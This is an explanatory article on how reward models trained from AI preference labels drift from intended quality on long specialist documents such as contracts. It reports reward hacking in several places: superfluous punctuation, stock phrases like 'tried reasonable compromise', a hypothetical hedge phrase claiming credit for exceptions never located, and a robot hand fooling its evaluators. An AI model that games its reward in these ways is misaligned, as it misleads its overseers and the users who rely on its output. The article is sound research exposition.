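# Reward-model misalignment in reinforcement learning from AI feedback on long, complex documents

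## How a reward model learns from AI judgements, and where errors enter

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains a language model to write better responses when nobody can write a formula for their quality. Another language model, the AI labeller, compares pairs of responses and picks the better one in each. A reward model learns from those choices to score any response. Training then adjusts the policy, the model that people will eventually use, until its responses score well. RLAIF is based on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people make the comparisons. Its main attraction is lower cost. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) estimated in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* that AI labelling was more than ten times cheaper than human annotation.

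The reward model's score stands in for intended quality, which is what a competent expert who had read the whole document would value in the response. Drift is the gap between the score and intended quality, including any growth in that gap during training. Readers can often spot drift quickly when the document is a short everyday text, but it is much harder to see when the document is a contract, court ruling or clinical record.

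Suppose a manufacturer signs a sixty-page supply contract. Clause 14 caps the supplier's liability at the price paid in the previous year, but a line in Schedule 4, near the end, exempts the cost of product recalls from this cap. Summary A includes both the cap and the recall exception, while Summary B includes only the cap and reads more smoothly as a result. A lawyer who had read the whole contract would choose A, since a recall can cost many times the price of the goods.

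### From two summaries to a preference label

A model that can already write passable summaries produces two for the same contract. The AI labeller then receives a prompt containing instructions, the contract and both summaries. Lee and colleagues ended the prompt with a phrase such as "Preferred Response=" and read off the probabilities that the labeller assigned to "1" and "2" as the next token (a token is the word or word fragment in which a language model reads and writes). They rescaled these probabilities to sum to one, giving a soft label such as 0.6 for the first summary and 0.4 for the second. A simpler pipeline records only the preferred summary. Because the order of the summaries can sway the choice, Lee and colleagues ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

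The AI judge produces a preference label, which records that one response to a prompt beat another but not how much the difference mattered. The label is the same whether the losing response omitted an uncapped liability or contained a clumsy sentence. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) gives a numerical example. Evaluators always recognise one kind of response as worth 1. Another kind is worth 10 to them in 40% of cases, but in the other 60% they overlook its value and count it as 0. Pairwise comparison favours the first kind, which wins 60% of the time, even though the second has an average recognised value of 4. A summary whose merit is that it includes an easily missed exception is at a similar disadvantage.

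### From labels to scores

The usual bridge from labels to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each response a score r and makes the chance of winning depend on the difference:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

A classifier reward model outputs one number per response and no text. Suppose that, partway through training, it scores Summary A at 2.1 and Summary B at 1.4. The difference, or margin, is 0.7, and sigmoid(0.7) is 0.67, so the model predicts that the labeller will prefer A about two times in three. Adding ten points to both scores would not change this prediction, because it depends only on the margin.

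Training compares the prediction with the label. The loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual winner:

loss = −log sigmoid(r_winner − r_loser)

If the labeller chose A, the loss is −log 0.67, or about 0.40. If it chose B, the loss is −log 0.33, or about 1.10, and the correction to the scores is correspondingly larger. Over many similar pairs the two pulls balance where the predicted probability equals the share of labels that A actually wins. Call that share p. The margin then settles at the log-odds of p:

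r_A − r_B = log(p / (1 − p))

If labellers prefer summaries like A in 74% of such comparisons, training will widen the margin from 0.7 to 1.05. The formula has no term for whether a summary is right about Schedule 4, so the reward model learns the labellers' habits whether or not they favour accurate summaries.

### From scores to a policy

Training the policy repeats a short loop. The policy writes a summary, the reward model scores the finished text, and the algorithm shifts the policy's weights so that high-scoring summaries become more likely. Without any restraint, as Casper and colleagues note, language models in this loop often end up producing nonsense that happens to score well. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting point:

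maximise: average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is the contract, y is the summary, π is the policy, and π_ref is a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage of training. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from that of π_ref. It is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over summaries written by the current policy. The weight β controls how strongly training penalises this divergence.

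This objective has an exact solution, which is the starting point for the analysis in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026). The ideal policy multiplies the original probability of every response by exp(r/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. The odds of A against B therefore change by a factor of exp((r_A − r_B)/β). With a margin of 0.7 and β at 0.5, the factor is about 4, so a policy that began by writing A and B equally often would end by writing A about four times as often as B.

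When β is small, even a modest margin in reward makes the policy nearly certain to prefer the higher-scoring response. Lee and colleagues weighted the reward by 1 − β and the penalty by β. They set β to 0.05, which multiplies every margin by 19 in the ideal solution. Actual training moves the policy towards that solution but may not reach it.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same relation between reward and policy to train the policy on preference labels without a separate reward model. This removes one step from the pipeline but does not correct the labeller's errors.

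### Three sources of drift

Casper and colleagues group the failures of RLHF by whether they arise in collecting the feedback, fitting the reward model, or training the policy. The same division applies to RLAIF, where an AI labeller replaces the human.

The labeller may choose the wrong summary. On short Reddit posts, Lee and colleagues' best labeller agreed with human raters on 78.0% of pairs, counting only pairs on which the humans had been confident. Human raters of the same data agreed with one another 73–77% of the time, so taste explains only part of the disagreement. When the researchers swapped the order of the two summaries, their largest labeller picked the same position both times in 18% of pairs, and their smallest did so in 56%. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) lists two other tendencies from earlier research, a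 preference for longer answers and a preference for answers from models similar to the labeller.

Even with perfect labels, the reward model may learn the wrong rule. Casper and colleagues stress that many scoring rules fit the same finite set of comparisons, and some of them fail on new material. If the summaries that mention exceptions also happen to be longer, "longer is better" and "report the exceptions" fit the labels equally well. The reward model is also often smaller than the labeller. Lee and colleagues labelled with the largest version of Google's PaLM 2 and trained their reward models from the smallest. Their reward model for summaries agreed with held-out human preferences 74.2% of the time. The labeller's 78.0% comes from a different test set, so the difference between the two figures does not measure how much accuracy was lost between the labeller and the reward model.

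The policy can also find texts that the reward model overrates. The reward model learns from summaries written by an early version of the policy. As training changes how the policy writes, the scores become least reliable on the kind of text it is learning to produce. Lee and colleagues found superfluous full stops and spaces at the end of many trained summaries. They attributed these to possible "reward hacking", the exploitation of flaws in a reward, and removed them before human evaluation. A contract summariser might learn a less visible trick, such as closing every summary with "subject to the exceptions in the schedules", which earns the credit for Summary A even if the summariser has located nothing in Schedule 4. Training past the point where higher reward still means better responses is called over-optimisation, and experiments on summaries have since tracked how it develops.

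It is useful to distinguish these sources of error because different checks reveal them. A lawyer who checks the labels will catch only the labeller's mistakes. A test on held-out labels measures how well the reward model has copied the labeller, including the labeller's errors. Only someone who reads what the policy currently writes will find the empty closing phrase. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) makes the related point that benchmark accuracy on a fixed set of responses may mislead when the policy's own responses look different.

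### What length and specialist language add

A labeller may not see all the evidence in a long document. Lee and colleagues capped the labeller's input at 4,096 tokens and the reward model's at 1,152, of which 128 were for the summary. These limits suited Reddit posts, but a sixty-page contract runs to tens of thousands of tokens. A system that keeps only the opening would discard Schedule 4 before making any comparison, so its labels could not depend on the exception, however capable the labeller. Casper and colleagues call the general problem partial observability. They illustrate it with a robot hand that learned to move into the evaluators' line of sight instead of grasping the object, because the evaluators could not tell the difference on a flat screen.

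Longer context windows remove the truncation, but an AI labeller may still fail to connect a clause with a line fifty pages later. People can also miss errors when they have the whole text. In one experiment that Casper and colleagues cite, human evaluators missed over half of the critical errors in model-written summaries, even with unlimited time.

Long output causes a different difficulty. If the policy drafts a twenty-page memorandum on the contract, the statement about the liability cap is one sentence among hundreds, and the labeller must still give a single verdict on the whole. In the set-up of Lee and colleagues, the reward arrives only after the final token, so it does not distinguish the wrong sentence from the correct ones. Length also sways judgement. Human evaluators preferred the RLAIF summaries 71% of the time to those of the starting model, which had been fine-tuned on example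 summaries but not yet trained with a reward. The estimate fell to 59% after a statistical correction for the greater length of the RLAIF summaries.

The labeller can misjudge specialised language even when it has the right passage in view. Schedule 4 might read "Clause 14.2 shall not apply to Recall Costs", which contains neither "liability" nor "cap". To interpret this line, the labeller must use a definition given elsewhere and know that such a line removes a limit instead of adding one. An expert also knows which omissions are serious. Lee and colleagues advise extreme caution in medicine and law, where they hold that human experts who assign preferences under strict policies should be the gold standard.

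Length and specialisation do not always occur together. A novel is long but needs no legal training, whereas an indemnity clause is specialised but fits on half a page. A sixty-page contract is both long and specialised, so evidence about either difficulty alone is only partial evidence about the contract.

### Two labellers with almost the same accuracy

Suppose a firm is choosing between two AI labellers for its contract summaries. Labeller 1 picks the right summary in 74% of pairs, regardless of what the choice depends on. Labeller 2 is right on 90% of ordinary pairs but on only 30% of pairs where the choice depends on a buried exception, as it does with A and B. Such pairs make up 30% of the total, so Labeller 2 is right on 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 30% = 72% overall. If lawyers checked 500 pairs from each labeller, the sampling error could easily be larger than this two-point difference.

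The table traces both labellers' judgements through the pipeline, assuming that the reward model fits each kind of pair exactly and that the policy starts out writing the right and wrong summaries equally often.

| | Ordinary pairs (70%) | Buried-exception pairs (30%) | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller 1: right choices | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| Learned margin for the right summary | +1.05 | +1.05 | |
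| Right summaries from the ideal policy, β = 0.5 | 89% | 89% | 89% |
| Right summaries from the ideal policy, β = 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Labeller 2: right choices | 90% | 30% | 72% |
| Learned margin for the right summary | +2.20 | −0.85 | |
| Right summaries from the ideal policy, β = 0.5 | 99% | 16% | 74% |
| Right summaries from the ideal policy, β = 0.1 | 100% | 0% | 70% |

Labeller 1's mistakes shrink the margin but don't change its sign. The resulting reward model ranks every pair correctly, even though some of its training labels were wrong, and harder optimisation brings the policy closer to what the lawyer wants. With Labeller 2, the reward for stating a buried exception is negative, so harder optimisation removes nearly all of these exceptions from the summaries. The ordinary summaries still improve, which makes the product look better than before.

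An in-house test that compares each reward model with new choices by its own labeller could even favour the worse reward model. The model trained on Labeller 1 is always right, but it scores 74% because its labeller is right 74% of the time. The model trained on Labeller 2 scores 84% because it reproduces its labeller's usual choice, whether that choice is right or wrong.

The labellers differ in whether their errors are random or systematic. *ABC-Align* (2026) separates the two in a simulation where the true reward is a weighted sum of twenty features. Annotator noise is drawn anew for each comparison, while a biased AI teacher applies the same slightly wrong weights every time. Averaging removes the noise but not the error in the weights. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, work through the same algebra for human raters under strain. Even a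 systematic shift in the preference rate from 50% to 53% adds 0.12 to the reward margin, which multiplies the policy's odds by exp(0.12/β). Their hypothesis about human raters has not yet been tested against data, but the arithmetic applies equally to AI labels.

Experiments support at least the milder half of the example. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that a reward model built on an eight-billion-parameter language model stayed competitive with its noise-free version when 25% of the labels were randomly corrupted. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, flipped labels in a set of short assistant dialogues. Randomly flipping 10% lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points, although the margins shrank. At 30%, the effect depended heavily on which pairs were flipped. Flipping the pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the reward signal, while flipping those with the largest left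 it mostly intact. These were artificial flips on short texts, and a small margin is not the same as a buried exception. Still, the result suggests that an error rate alone does not sufficiently describe a set of labels.

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) describes label noise as typically concentrated on complex or ambiguous prompts, so Labeller 1's evenly spread errors seem less likely than Labeller 2's concentrated ones. Concentrated errors reverse the reward only if the labeller is right on fewer than half of the buried-exception pairs. At 55% accuracy on these pairs, the margin is +0.20, which is weak but has the right sign; at 45%, it is −0.20. Only measurements on long specialist documents can establish whether accuracy falls below one half.

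A reversed margin also does most harm when the policy produces both kinds of response fairly often, as with a summariser that sometimes reports scheduled exceptions and sometimes omits them. Shapira and colleagues prove that this kind of training makes an unwanted behaviour more common exactly when the behaviour is positively correlated with exponentially weighted reward among the original policy's responses. If the behaviour is either present or absent, the size of the change also depends on how often the original policy shows it, and is small when the policy does so almost never or almost always. Consistent with this, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) find in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that a wrong reward for a response the policy hardly ever writes has little effect on training. They also show that some errors help by steering the policy away from mediocre responses on which it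 would otherwise stall.

Overall accuracy doesn't measure any of this, because it counts every wrongly ranked pair equally. Lee and colleagues ran into this problem in one comparison of two reward models for summaries, where the model with 77.9% accuracy produced a worse policy than the one with 74.2%. They ask for more rigorous experiments before anyone draws firm conclusions.

Collecting more labels helps with Labeller 1's errors but not with Labeller 2's. Labeller 2 is right on 30% of buried-exception pairs, and the standard error of that estimate falls from about 4.6 points with 100 pairs to about half a point with 10,000. The extra labels only bring the reward model's learned margin closer to the wrong value, −0.85. Majority voting also helps only Labeller 1. With five independent runs per pair, Labeller 1's majority is right 89% of the time, while Labeller 2's accuracy on buried exceptions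 falls from 30% to 16%.

Xia and colleagues warn that adding a small number of human comparisons to a large body of AI labels does not in general correct the bias. In the contract example, if lawyers replaced a random 5% of Labeller 2's choices with correct ones, the margin on buried exceptions would move from −0.85 to −0.69. To bring it to zero, they would have to relabel 29% of all pairs, or about 9% if someone could tell in advance which pairs depend on a buried exception.

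## From human-labelled to AI-labelled summaries, 2020–2023

Researchers trained reward models for summaries on human labels before they tried AI labels, and they had problems with the human labels from the start. In a 2019 OpenAI project, the policy learned to write summaries that the hired labellers rated highly but the researchers thought fairly poor. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), several of whom had worked on that project, supervised their labellers much more closely for *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They gave the labellers paid training, discussed hard cases in a shared chat room and dismissed the weakest performers. In a sample of comparisons, the labellers then agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another.

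### Reddit posts, 2020

The task was to summarise a post from the discussion site Reddit in fewer than 48 tokens. No post was longer than 512 tokens, roughly a page, so a labeller could easily read all of it before choosing. About two thirds of the posts concerned relationships. A legal advice forum supplied 1.7% of the posts and a medical questions forum 0.2%, and even these were mostly laypeople's accounts of their own problems. Stiennon and colleagues chose Reddit because news articles were too easy to summarise. Their labellers preferred the first three sentences of a news article to its human-written summary.

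The researchers collected 64,832 comparisons and used them to train reward models and policies with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. Labellers compared each policy's summaries with those written by the posts' own authors, and preferred the smaller policy's 61% of the time. A model ten times larger, trained only to imitate the authors' summaries, won 43% of the time. The policies had learned to write close to the length limit. A statistical correction for length lowered their win rates by about five percentage points, but the larger policy still won about 65% of its comparisons.

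However, the authors' summaries were easy to beat. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* that many of them were bad, and that the 2020 study had not tested whether imitating a similar number of well-written examples would have worked as well as learning from comparisons. They tested this on short passages from books. With up to 5,000–10,000 examples, imitation did about as well as learning from comparisons. Beyond that, comparisons helped more. A policy trained on 10,000 examples and 10,000 comparisons clearly outperformed one trained on 20,000 examples, and labellers could make three comparisons in the time it took to write one example.

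Stiennon and colleagues also tested what their reward models had learned. When they swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger model scored the original higher in 97% of cases. When a labeller had improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the shorter version 76% of the time, but the larger model scored it higher only 63% of the time by one count in the paper and 66% by another. Because the model had learned from human labels, this additional bias towards longer summaries arose in the model itself.

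The smaller reward model had another weakness. The researchers took summaries of posts from a forum where people share embarrassing stories without asking for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end of each. The smaller model scored the altered summary higher in about two thirds of cases, and the larger model in about a quarter. Most of the training posts were requests for advice, so the question usually belonged in the summary, and the smaller model had probably learned to treat it as a sign of quality. The contract summariser that ends every summary with "subject to the exceptions in the schedules" would be exploiting the same kind of flaw.

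### Optimising too far

In the 2020 study, Stiennon and colleagues also trained a series of policies against an earlier version of their reward model, weakening the KL penalty each time so that the policies could exploit such flaws more. The summaries improved at first. With more optimisation, the labellers liked them less, although the reward model predicted that they would like them more, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

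The researchers published eight samples from a policy at a KL divergence of about 250, whereas their final policies stopped at 14 and 18. One post came from a tenant whose landlord had not repaired a broken fridge after a month of discussions. The over-optimised summary begins "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" All eight samples contain the words "negatively effecting", and six mention a compromise that somebody has already tried. None of the posters' own summaries mentions a compromise, so the compromise looks like a stock phrase that scored well.

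Stiennon and colleagues note that these summaries still convey the rough gist of the posts. Any reader would notice the misspellings, but the stock compromise is more worrying for long documents, because a fluent sentence like that looks like a fact and a reader can reject it only by checking the source.

The same study gives some reason to prefer a learned reward to ROUGE, the metric it replaced, which scores a summary by its word overlap with a reference summary. Selecting summaries by ROUGE also led to over-optimisation, and quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with the reward models.

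### Whole books, 2021

The labellers could check each summary of a Reddit post against the whole post. Wu and colleagues, also at OpenAI, wanted to train a policy on books, mostly novels, averaging more than 100,000 words. Having labellers read the whole book first would have made each data point more than 50 times as expensive. The researchers' GPT-3 models could also process only 2,048 tokens at a time. They split each book into parts to get around both problems.

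A fixed algorithm cuts the text into passages of about 600 tokens, which gives some 200 passages for an average book. The policy summarises each passage in at most 128 tokens, using its summaries of earlier passages as context. The algorithm then joins groups of 10 to 13 neighbouring summaries into new texts, which the same policy summarises. At higher levels, it joins up to eight summaries at a time. After about four rounds, one summary of the whole book remains.

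Labellers compared two summaries of the same piece, judging them only against the text the policy had received. At the higher levels, that text was a string of model-written summaries. The policy also received a separate reward for each piece, so a mistake that became visible at the top level did not lower the reward for the piece where it arose.

Errors pass upwards because labellers treat lower-level summaries as source text. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a character is asked for her hand. The surrounding chapter makes clear that the request is for a dance, but the policy was given only the passage and wrote that someone had asked for "her hand in marriage". The labeller at the next level receives this mistake as part of the source text, so a summary that repeats it is faithful to that text and deserves a good label. Every label above the first mistake can therefore be correct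 under the labeller's instructions even though the summary of the book is wrong.

Omissions behave similarly, because no later round can restore a detail that an earlier one dropped. A contract of 30,000 tokens would yield 50 passages and need about three rounds. If each round kept an important detail 90% of the time, the detail would reach the final summary 73% of the time. But "Clause 14.2 shall not apply to Recall Costs" looks minor in a passage that does not contain Clause 14. If the first round kept that line only half the time, it would reach the final summary 41% of the time. These rates are invented, but Wu and colleagues describe the same difficulty with mystery novels, where an early detail turns out to matter only later. They also mention themes built from many small hints, each too minor to include in a chapter summary.

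To test the finished system, the researchers took the 40 most popular books of 2020, none of which the model could have seen in training, and had two labellers read each one. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7 and over 15% scored 5, but the average was well below that of human summaries. Many of the model's summaries read like lists of events. Whole-book summaries also scored lower than summaries of any single piece. The researchers attributed this to errors accumulating from level to level.

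Training on the upper levels did not solve this. A policy trained only on the first small branch of each book did as well as one trained on all levels, and the last model trained on all levels was noticeably worse than its predecessor. One possible reason, according to Wu and colleagues, is that whenever training changes how the policy summarises passages, it also changes the texts passed to the higher levels, so the policy keeps receiving inputs unlike those it trained on.

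Context windows have since grown long enough to hold a whole contract, which removes one of the two reasons for splitting documents. The other reason, that the evaluator cannot read everything, has lasted longer. Pipelines in 2024 and 2025 again split long documents so that an AI model could judge the parts.

### The laws of over-optimisation, 2022

Stiennon and colleagues had drawn one curve of quality against optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, looked for a general formula for such curves. Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements required, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters, itself trained on human labels, in place of human labellers. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses to everyday instructions, always choosing the response that it scored higher. The researchers trained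 smaller reward models, the proxies, on 90,000 of these labels, then optimised a policy against each proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

They optimised in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-N, in which the policy writes N responses and the proxy picks one. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and its starting point, and let R be the gain in gold score, which stands for true reward. The curves fitted these formulas:

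best-of-N: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

The coefficient a reflects how fast true reward rises at first, and b reflects how strongly over-optimisation later reduces it. Both depend on the proxy and the optimisation method. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing data only up to N = 1,000, where the KL divergence is about 6, and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000, where the divergence is about 10.

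In the second formula, the slope of R is a − b − b·log d. With the illustrative values a = 1 and b = 0.5, which do not come from any experiment, R peaks where log d = a/b − 1 = 1. At the peak, d is about 2.72, the KL divergence (d squared) is about 7.4, and the gain is 1.36. The gain declines slowly at first, to 1.12 at a KL divergence of 20, and reaches zero at about 55, where log d = a/b = 2. At 100 it is −1.51, so the policy is much worse than before training.

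The proxy's score keeps rising, roughly in proportion to d, so a developer who watches only that score would see no sign of the peak at 7.4 or of the losses beyond 55. The right stopping point would also be hard to predict under this formula. If b were 0.6 instead of 0.5, the peak would come at a KL divergence of 3.8, about half the original value.

Gao and colleagues interpret the two coefficients with the help of a simple model. Suppose that the proxy score is the true reward plus independent random noise, and that both follow normal distributions. Then the expected true gain is the proxy gain multiplied by

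Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise))

If the noise has half the variance of the true reward, two thirds of any gain in the proxy score is real. The fraction is always positive, so this kind of noise reduces the benefit of optimisation but never reverses it. The researchers instead attribute the downturn mainly to policies that write texts unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the proxy keeps rewarding length well past the point where it helps. The researchers had seen trained policies produce very long answers to questions that needed short ones.

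In the same experiments, larger proxies had a smaller b, so over-optimisation set in later. More labels also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, the proxies did little better than chance, and repeating the same comparisons four times made no difference. A larger policy gained less from training because it started from a higher level, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller policy's.

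In these experiments, the KL penalty did not improve the true reward reached at any given KL divergence. It only made training settle earlier, which a developer could also achieve by stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Their formula also suggests that fresh labels should help. If developers collect new labels and train a new reward model at each of k equal stages, the final gain rises by b·d·log k. In the worked example, replacing the reward model once, halfway to the point where all gain disappears, would raise the gain at that point from zero to about 2.56. This assumes that a and b stay the same from stage to stage, which Gao and colleagues did not test.

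For contracts, the main limitation of these laws is that the labels contained no errors by the gold model's own standard. The curves measure how far optimisation moves a policy from its labeller's preferences, but not how far those preferences are from what people want. Gao and colleagues name this omission as the main limitation of their study. If an AI labeller overlooks Schedule 4, "true reward" in this sense does not account for it either.

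One of their examples shows the difference. A user asks, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 responses, the one with the highest proxy score is "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, the proxy's top choice is a sentence about tornadoes, with a gold score of −0.34, which is over-optimisation as the laws describe it. Among 30,000, it is a sentence about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. Scores for a single question are noisy, but a person would probably not prefer the pothole answer to "A sponge".

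Later work has extended and qualified the laws. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that DPO and related methods also over-optimise, even though they have no separate reward model to exploit. With GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of true quality, the reinforcement-learning formula fitted the results well, but a quadratic curve in d fitted them about equally well, so the exact shape is uncertain. Correcting for length in the training objective did not solve the problem and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no explicit law for its effect, so developers cannot use their formulas to work out how many labels a new task needs.

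### AI labels, 2022–2023

RLAIF began with safety training for chat assistants. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained an assistant to be helpful and harmless without human labels for harm. People supplied the preferences about helpfulness, while a language model made the harmlessness comparisons, guided by a short list of written principles called a constitution.

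Bai and colleagues hoped that AI systems could eventually help people supervise other AI systems. They also wanted to stop their assistant from giving evasive answers, make the principles behind its training easier to inspect, and avoid collecting new human labels whenever they changed the objective. Avoiding new labels would appeal to anyone who has to pay lawyers to compare contract summaries. But nobody can tell which of two contract summaries is accurate without consulting the contract, whereas a labeller can usually recognise a harmful reply from the conversation alone.

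In a study first released in 2023, Lee and colleagues tested whether AI labels worked as well as human ones, which Bai and colleagues had not done. The study compared RLAIF with RLHF on summaries, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. Lee and colleagues used Reddit posts and human preferences from Stiennon and colleagues for summaries, and human preferences from Anthropic for dialogue. Human evaluators ranked the outputs.

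| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF preferred to the starting model | 71% | 63% |
| RLHF preferred to the starting model | 73% | 64% |
| RLAIF preferred to RLHF | 50% | 52% |
| RLAIF with a small labeller preferred to the starting model | 68% | not tested |
| Direct scoring preferred to the starting model | 74% | 66% |

The differences between RLAIF and RLHF in the table are within statistical error. RLAIF did better than RLHF on harmless dialogue, where evaluators judged each reply separately. They rated 88% of its replies harmless, compared with 76% for RLHF and 64% for the starting model.

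Length accounts for part of the gains, as it did in 2020, but both trained policies still outperformed the starting model after the correction for length. On another set of human preferences, collected at Stanford, the correction removed any meaningful improvement for both RLAIF and RLHF. Lee and colleagues then left this set out of their main experiments.

With the best prompts, the AI labeller's verdicts matched people's 78.0% of the time on summaries, 69.1% on dialogue helpfulness and 72.1% on dialogue harmlessness. For summaries, detailed instructions and a request for reasoning before the verdict improved agreement. Worked examples lowered it, to 69.8% with eight examples. Averaging over several sampled lines of reasoning also lowered agreement.

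The labeller's size affected agreement more than the prompt did. Agreement on summaries fell to 73.8% with a smaller version of PaLM 2 and to 62.7% with the smallest, 15 points below the largest. Yet this drop lowered the trained policy's quality by a few points at most. A policy trained on the smallest model's labels beat the starting model 68% of the time, against 71% with the largest labeller, and the difference was not statistically significant.

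Position bias, which was strongest in the smallest labeller, may explain part of this. When a labeller strongly preferred whichever summary came first, averaging its results over both orders largely cancelled that preference and left a label close to 50–50. Such a label gives the reward model little information but does not train it towards the wrong answer. The small labeller's errors would then resemble those of Labeller 1 in the contract example. Averaging does not correct the error when a labeller overlooks Schedule 4 in both orders.

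Lee and colleagues also tried direct scoring, in which the labeller grades the policy's responses during training, without a reward model. Given the source and one response, the labeller assigns a probability to each grade from 1 to 10. The reward is the average grade, weighted by these probabilities and rescaled to run from −1 to 1. With the smallest PaLM 2 as the labeller, human evaluators preferred the resulting summaries 60% of the time over those from a policy trained with a reward model based on the same labeller's choices. In helpful dialogue, the policy improved even though the labeller was the same model as the starting policy.

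Direct scoring uses no reward model, so it avoids two of the sources of drift in the standard pipeline. A reward model can copy the labeller badly, and it can go out of date as the policy changes. The labeller's own errors remain, and the policy now trains directly against them. Scoring also takes much more compute as sources get longer, because the labeller has to read the source again for every response. Stiennon and colleagues trained their policies on a million summaries. To score that many summaries of 30,000-token contracts, a labeller would have to read 30 billion tokens.

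When Lee and colleagues read the summaries side by side, they found that the RLHF summaries sometimes contained plausible but invented details where the RLAIF summaries did not. One gave the author's age as 20, which was not in the post. The RLAIF summaries were sometimes less fluent, and several ended with "How do I get over this?", a question that was not in the post. This closely resembles the "What should I do?" that the smaller reward model of 2020 had overrated, and the posts came from the same collection. A blind comparison of 70 pairs found no significant difference between the methods in accuracy, coverage or coherence, so these may be isolated cases.

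Lee and colleagues' findings about summaries all come from those short posts. Both their AI labeller and the people whose preferences served as the standard could take in a whole post at once. The results therefore show that AI labels can replace human ones when both kinds of labeller can easily check the summary. Neither can easily check a summary of a sixty-page contract, and equal performance there might only mean that both miss the same exception. The agreement rates also describe models from 2023, and today's labellers are much more capable. Their accuracy on long specialist documents needs to be measured separately.

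### A preference for longer answers

Stiennon and colleagues had found a bias towards length in a reward model trained on human labels. With AI labels, the bias can enter one step earlier, in the labels themselves. In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 preferred longer answers more than people did, and proposed a way to measure the difference. Longer answers are often better, and people favour them too, so only GPT-4's additional preference for length counts as bias.

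The two biases could add up. If an AI labeller favours length more than people do, and a reward model then favours length more than its labels justify, both biases increase the policy's reward for padding. Neither study measured the combined effect.

More recent evidence shows that verbosity bias depends on the model. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compares five AI judges. Most still favoured longer responses, but Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter ones. When the shorter response was worse because part of its content was missing, all five judges chose the complete version in at least 88% of cases. A developer can therefore reduce verbosity bias by choosing a different labeller, at least for short answers. For contracts, a preference for brevity is not obviously safer. Summary B is the shorter of the two and leaves out the recall exception, so a labeller that favours concise answers and has missed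 Schedule 4 would be more likely to choose it.

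## AI feedback extended to long documents, 2024–2025

By 2024, several language models could process more than 100,000 tokens, enough for a whole sixty-page contract. An AI labeller could now receive Clause 14 and Schedule 4 along with both summaries and pick the better summary directly, as labellers had done for Reddit posts. Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2024) tested this approach in *LongReward* with GLM-4, a large model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. They hand-rated responses to questions about long documents and formed 464 pairs. With the document in its prompt, GLM-4 picked the response that people preferred in 57.1% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. A reward model that received only the question and the responses did so in 58.3%.

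A long context window was not enough to make GLM-4 a good labeller. Its agreement with people rose to 66.2% when the researchers split the judgement into many small checks.

### Checking a response by fact and by passage

LongReward uses GLM-4 to score responses, without a trained reward model. GLM-4 rates each response from 0 to 10 on four criteria, and the reward is the average. It scores two of the criteria, helpfulness and logicality, without the document. Helpfulness is whether the response answers the question in the form the user wanted, and logicality is whether it avoids contradictions and calculation errors. For both, GLM-4 is given a few scored examples and writes a short analysis before giving its score.

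Faithfulness is whether the document supports what the response claims. GLM-4 first splits the response into factual statements, roughly one per sentence, and leaves out introductions, summaries and anything the response merely infers from its own earlier sentences. For each statement, a search system then finds the five most similar passages of 128 tokens in the document. GLM-4 compares the statement with these passages and gives it 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support or 0 for none. With n statements and support values a₁ to aₙ, the mark is

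faithfulness = 10 × (a₁ + … + aₙ) / n

Completeness measures whether the response leaves out anything important. Language models tend to overlook material in the middle or towards the end of a long text, so the procedure cuts the document into passages of 4,096 tokens (eight passages for a 30,000-token contract). GLM-4 reads each passage separately and extracts whatever bears on the question. It then scores the response against all the extracts together.

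Suppose LongReward scores the two contract summaries. Summary B states that Clause 14 caps the supplier's liability at the previous year's price. The search returns Clause 14 and four similar passages, totaling 640 tokens, or about 2% of the contract. The sentence scores 1 because Clause 14 fully supports it, even though Schedule 4 qualifies the cap. Summary A adds that the supplier's liability for recalls has no limit. No passage states this. A lawyer infers it from Clause 14 and Schedule 4 together, but GLM-4's instructions limit full support to statements that almost exactly match part of a passage. The most valuable sentence in either summary could therefore score 0.5 or 0, and LongReward could rate Summary B as more faithful.

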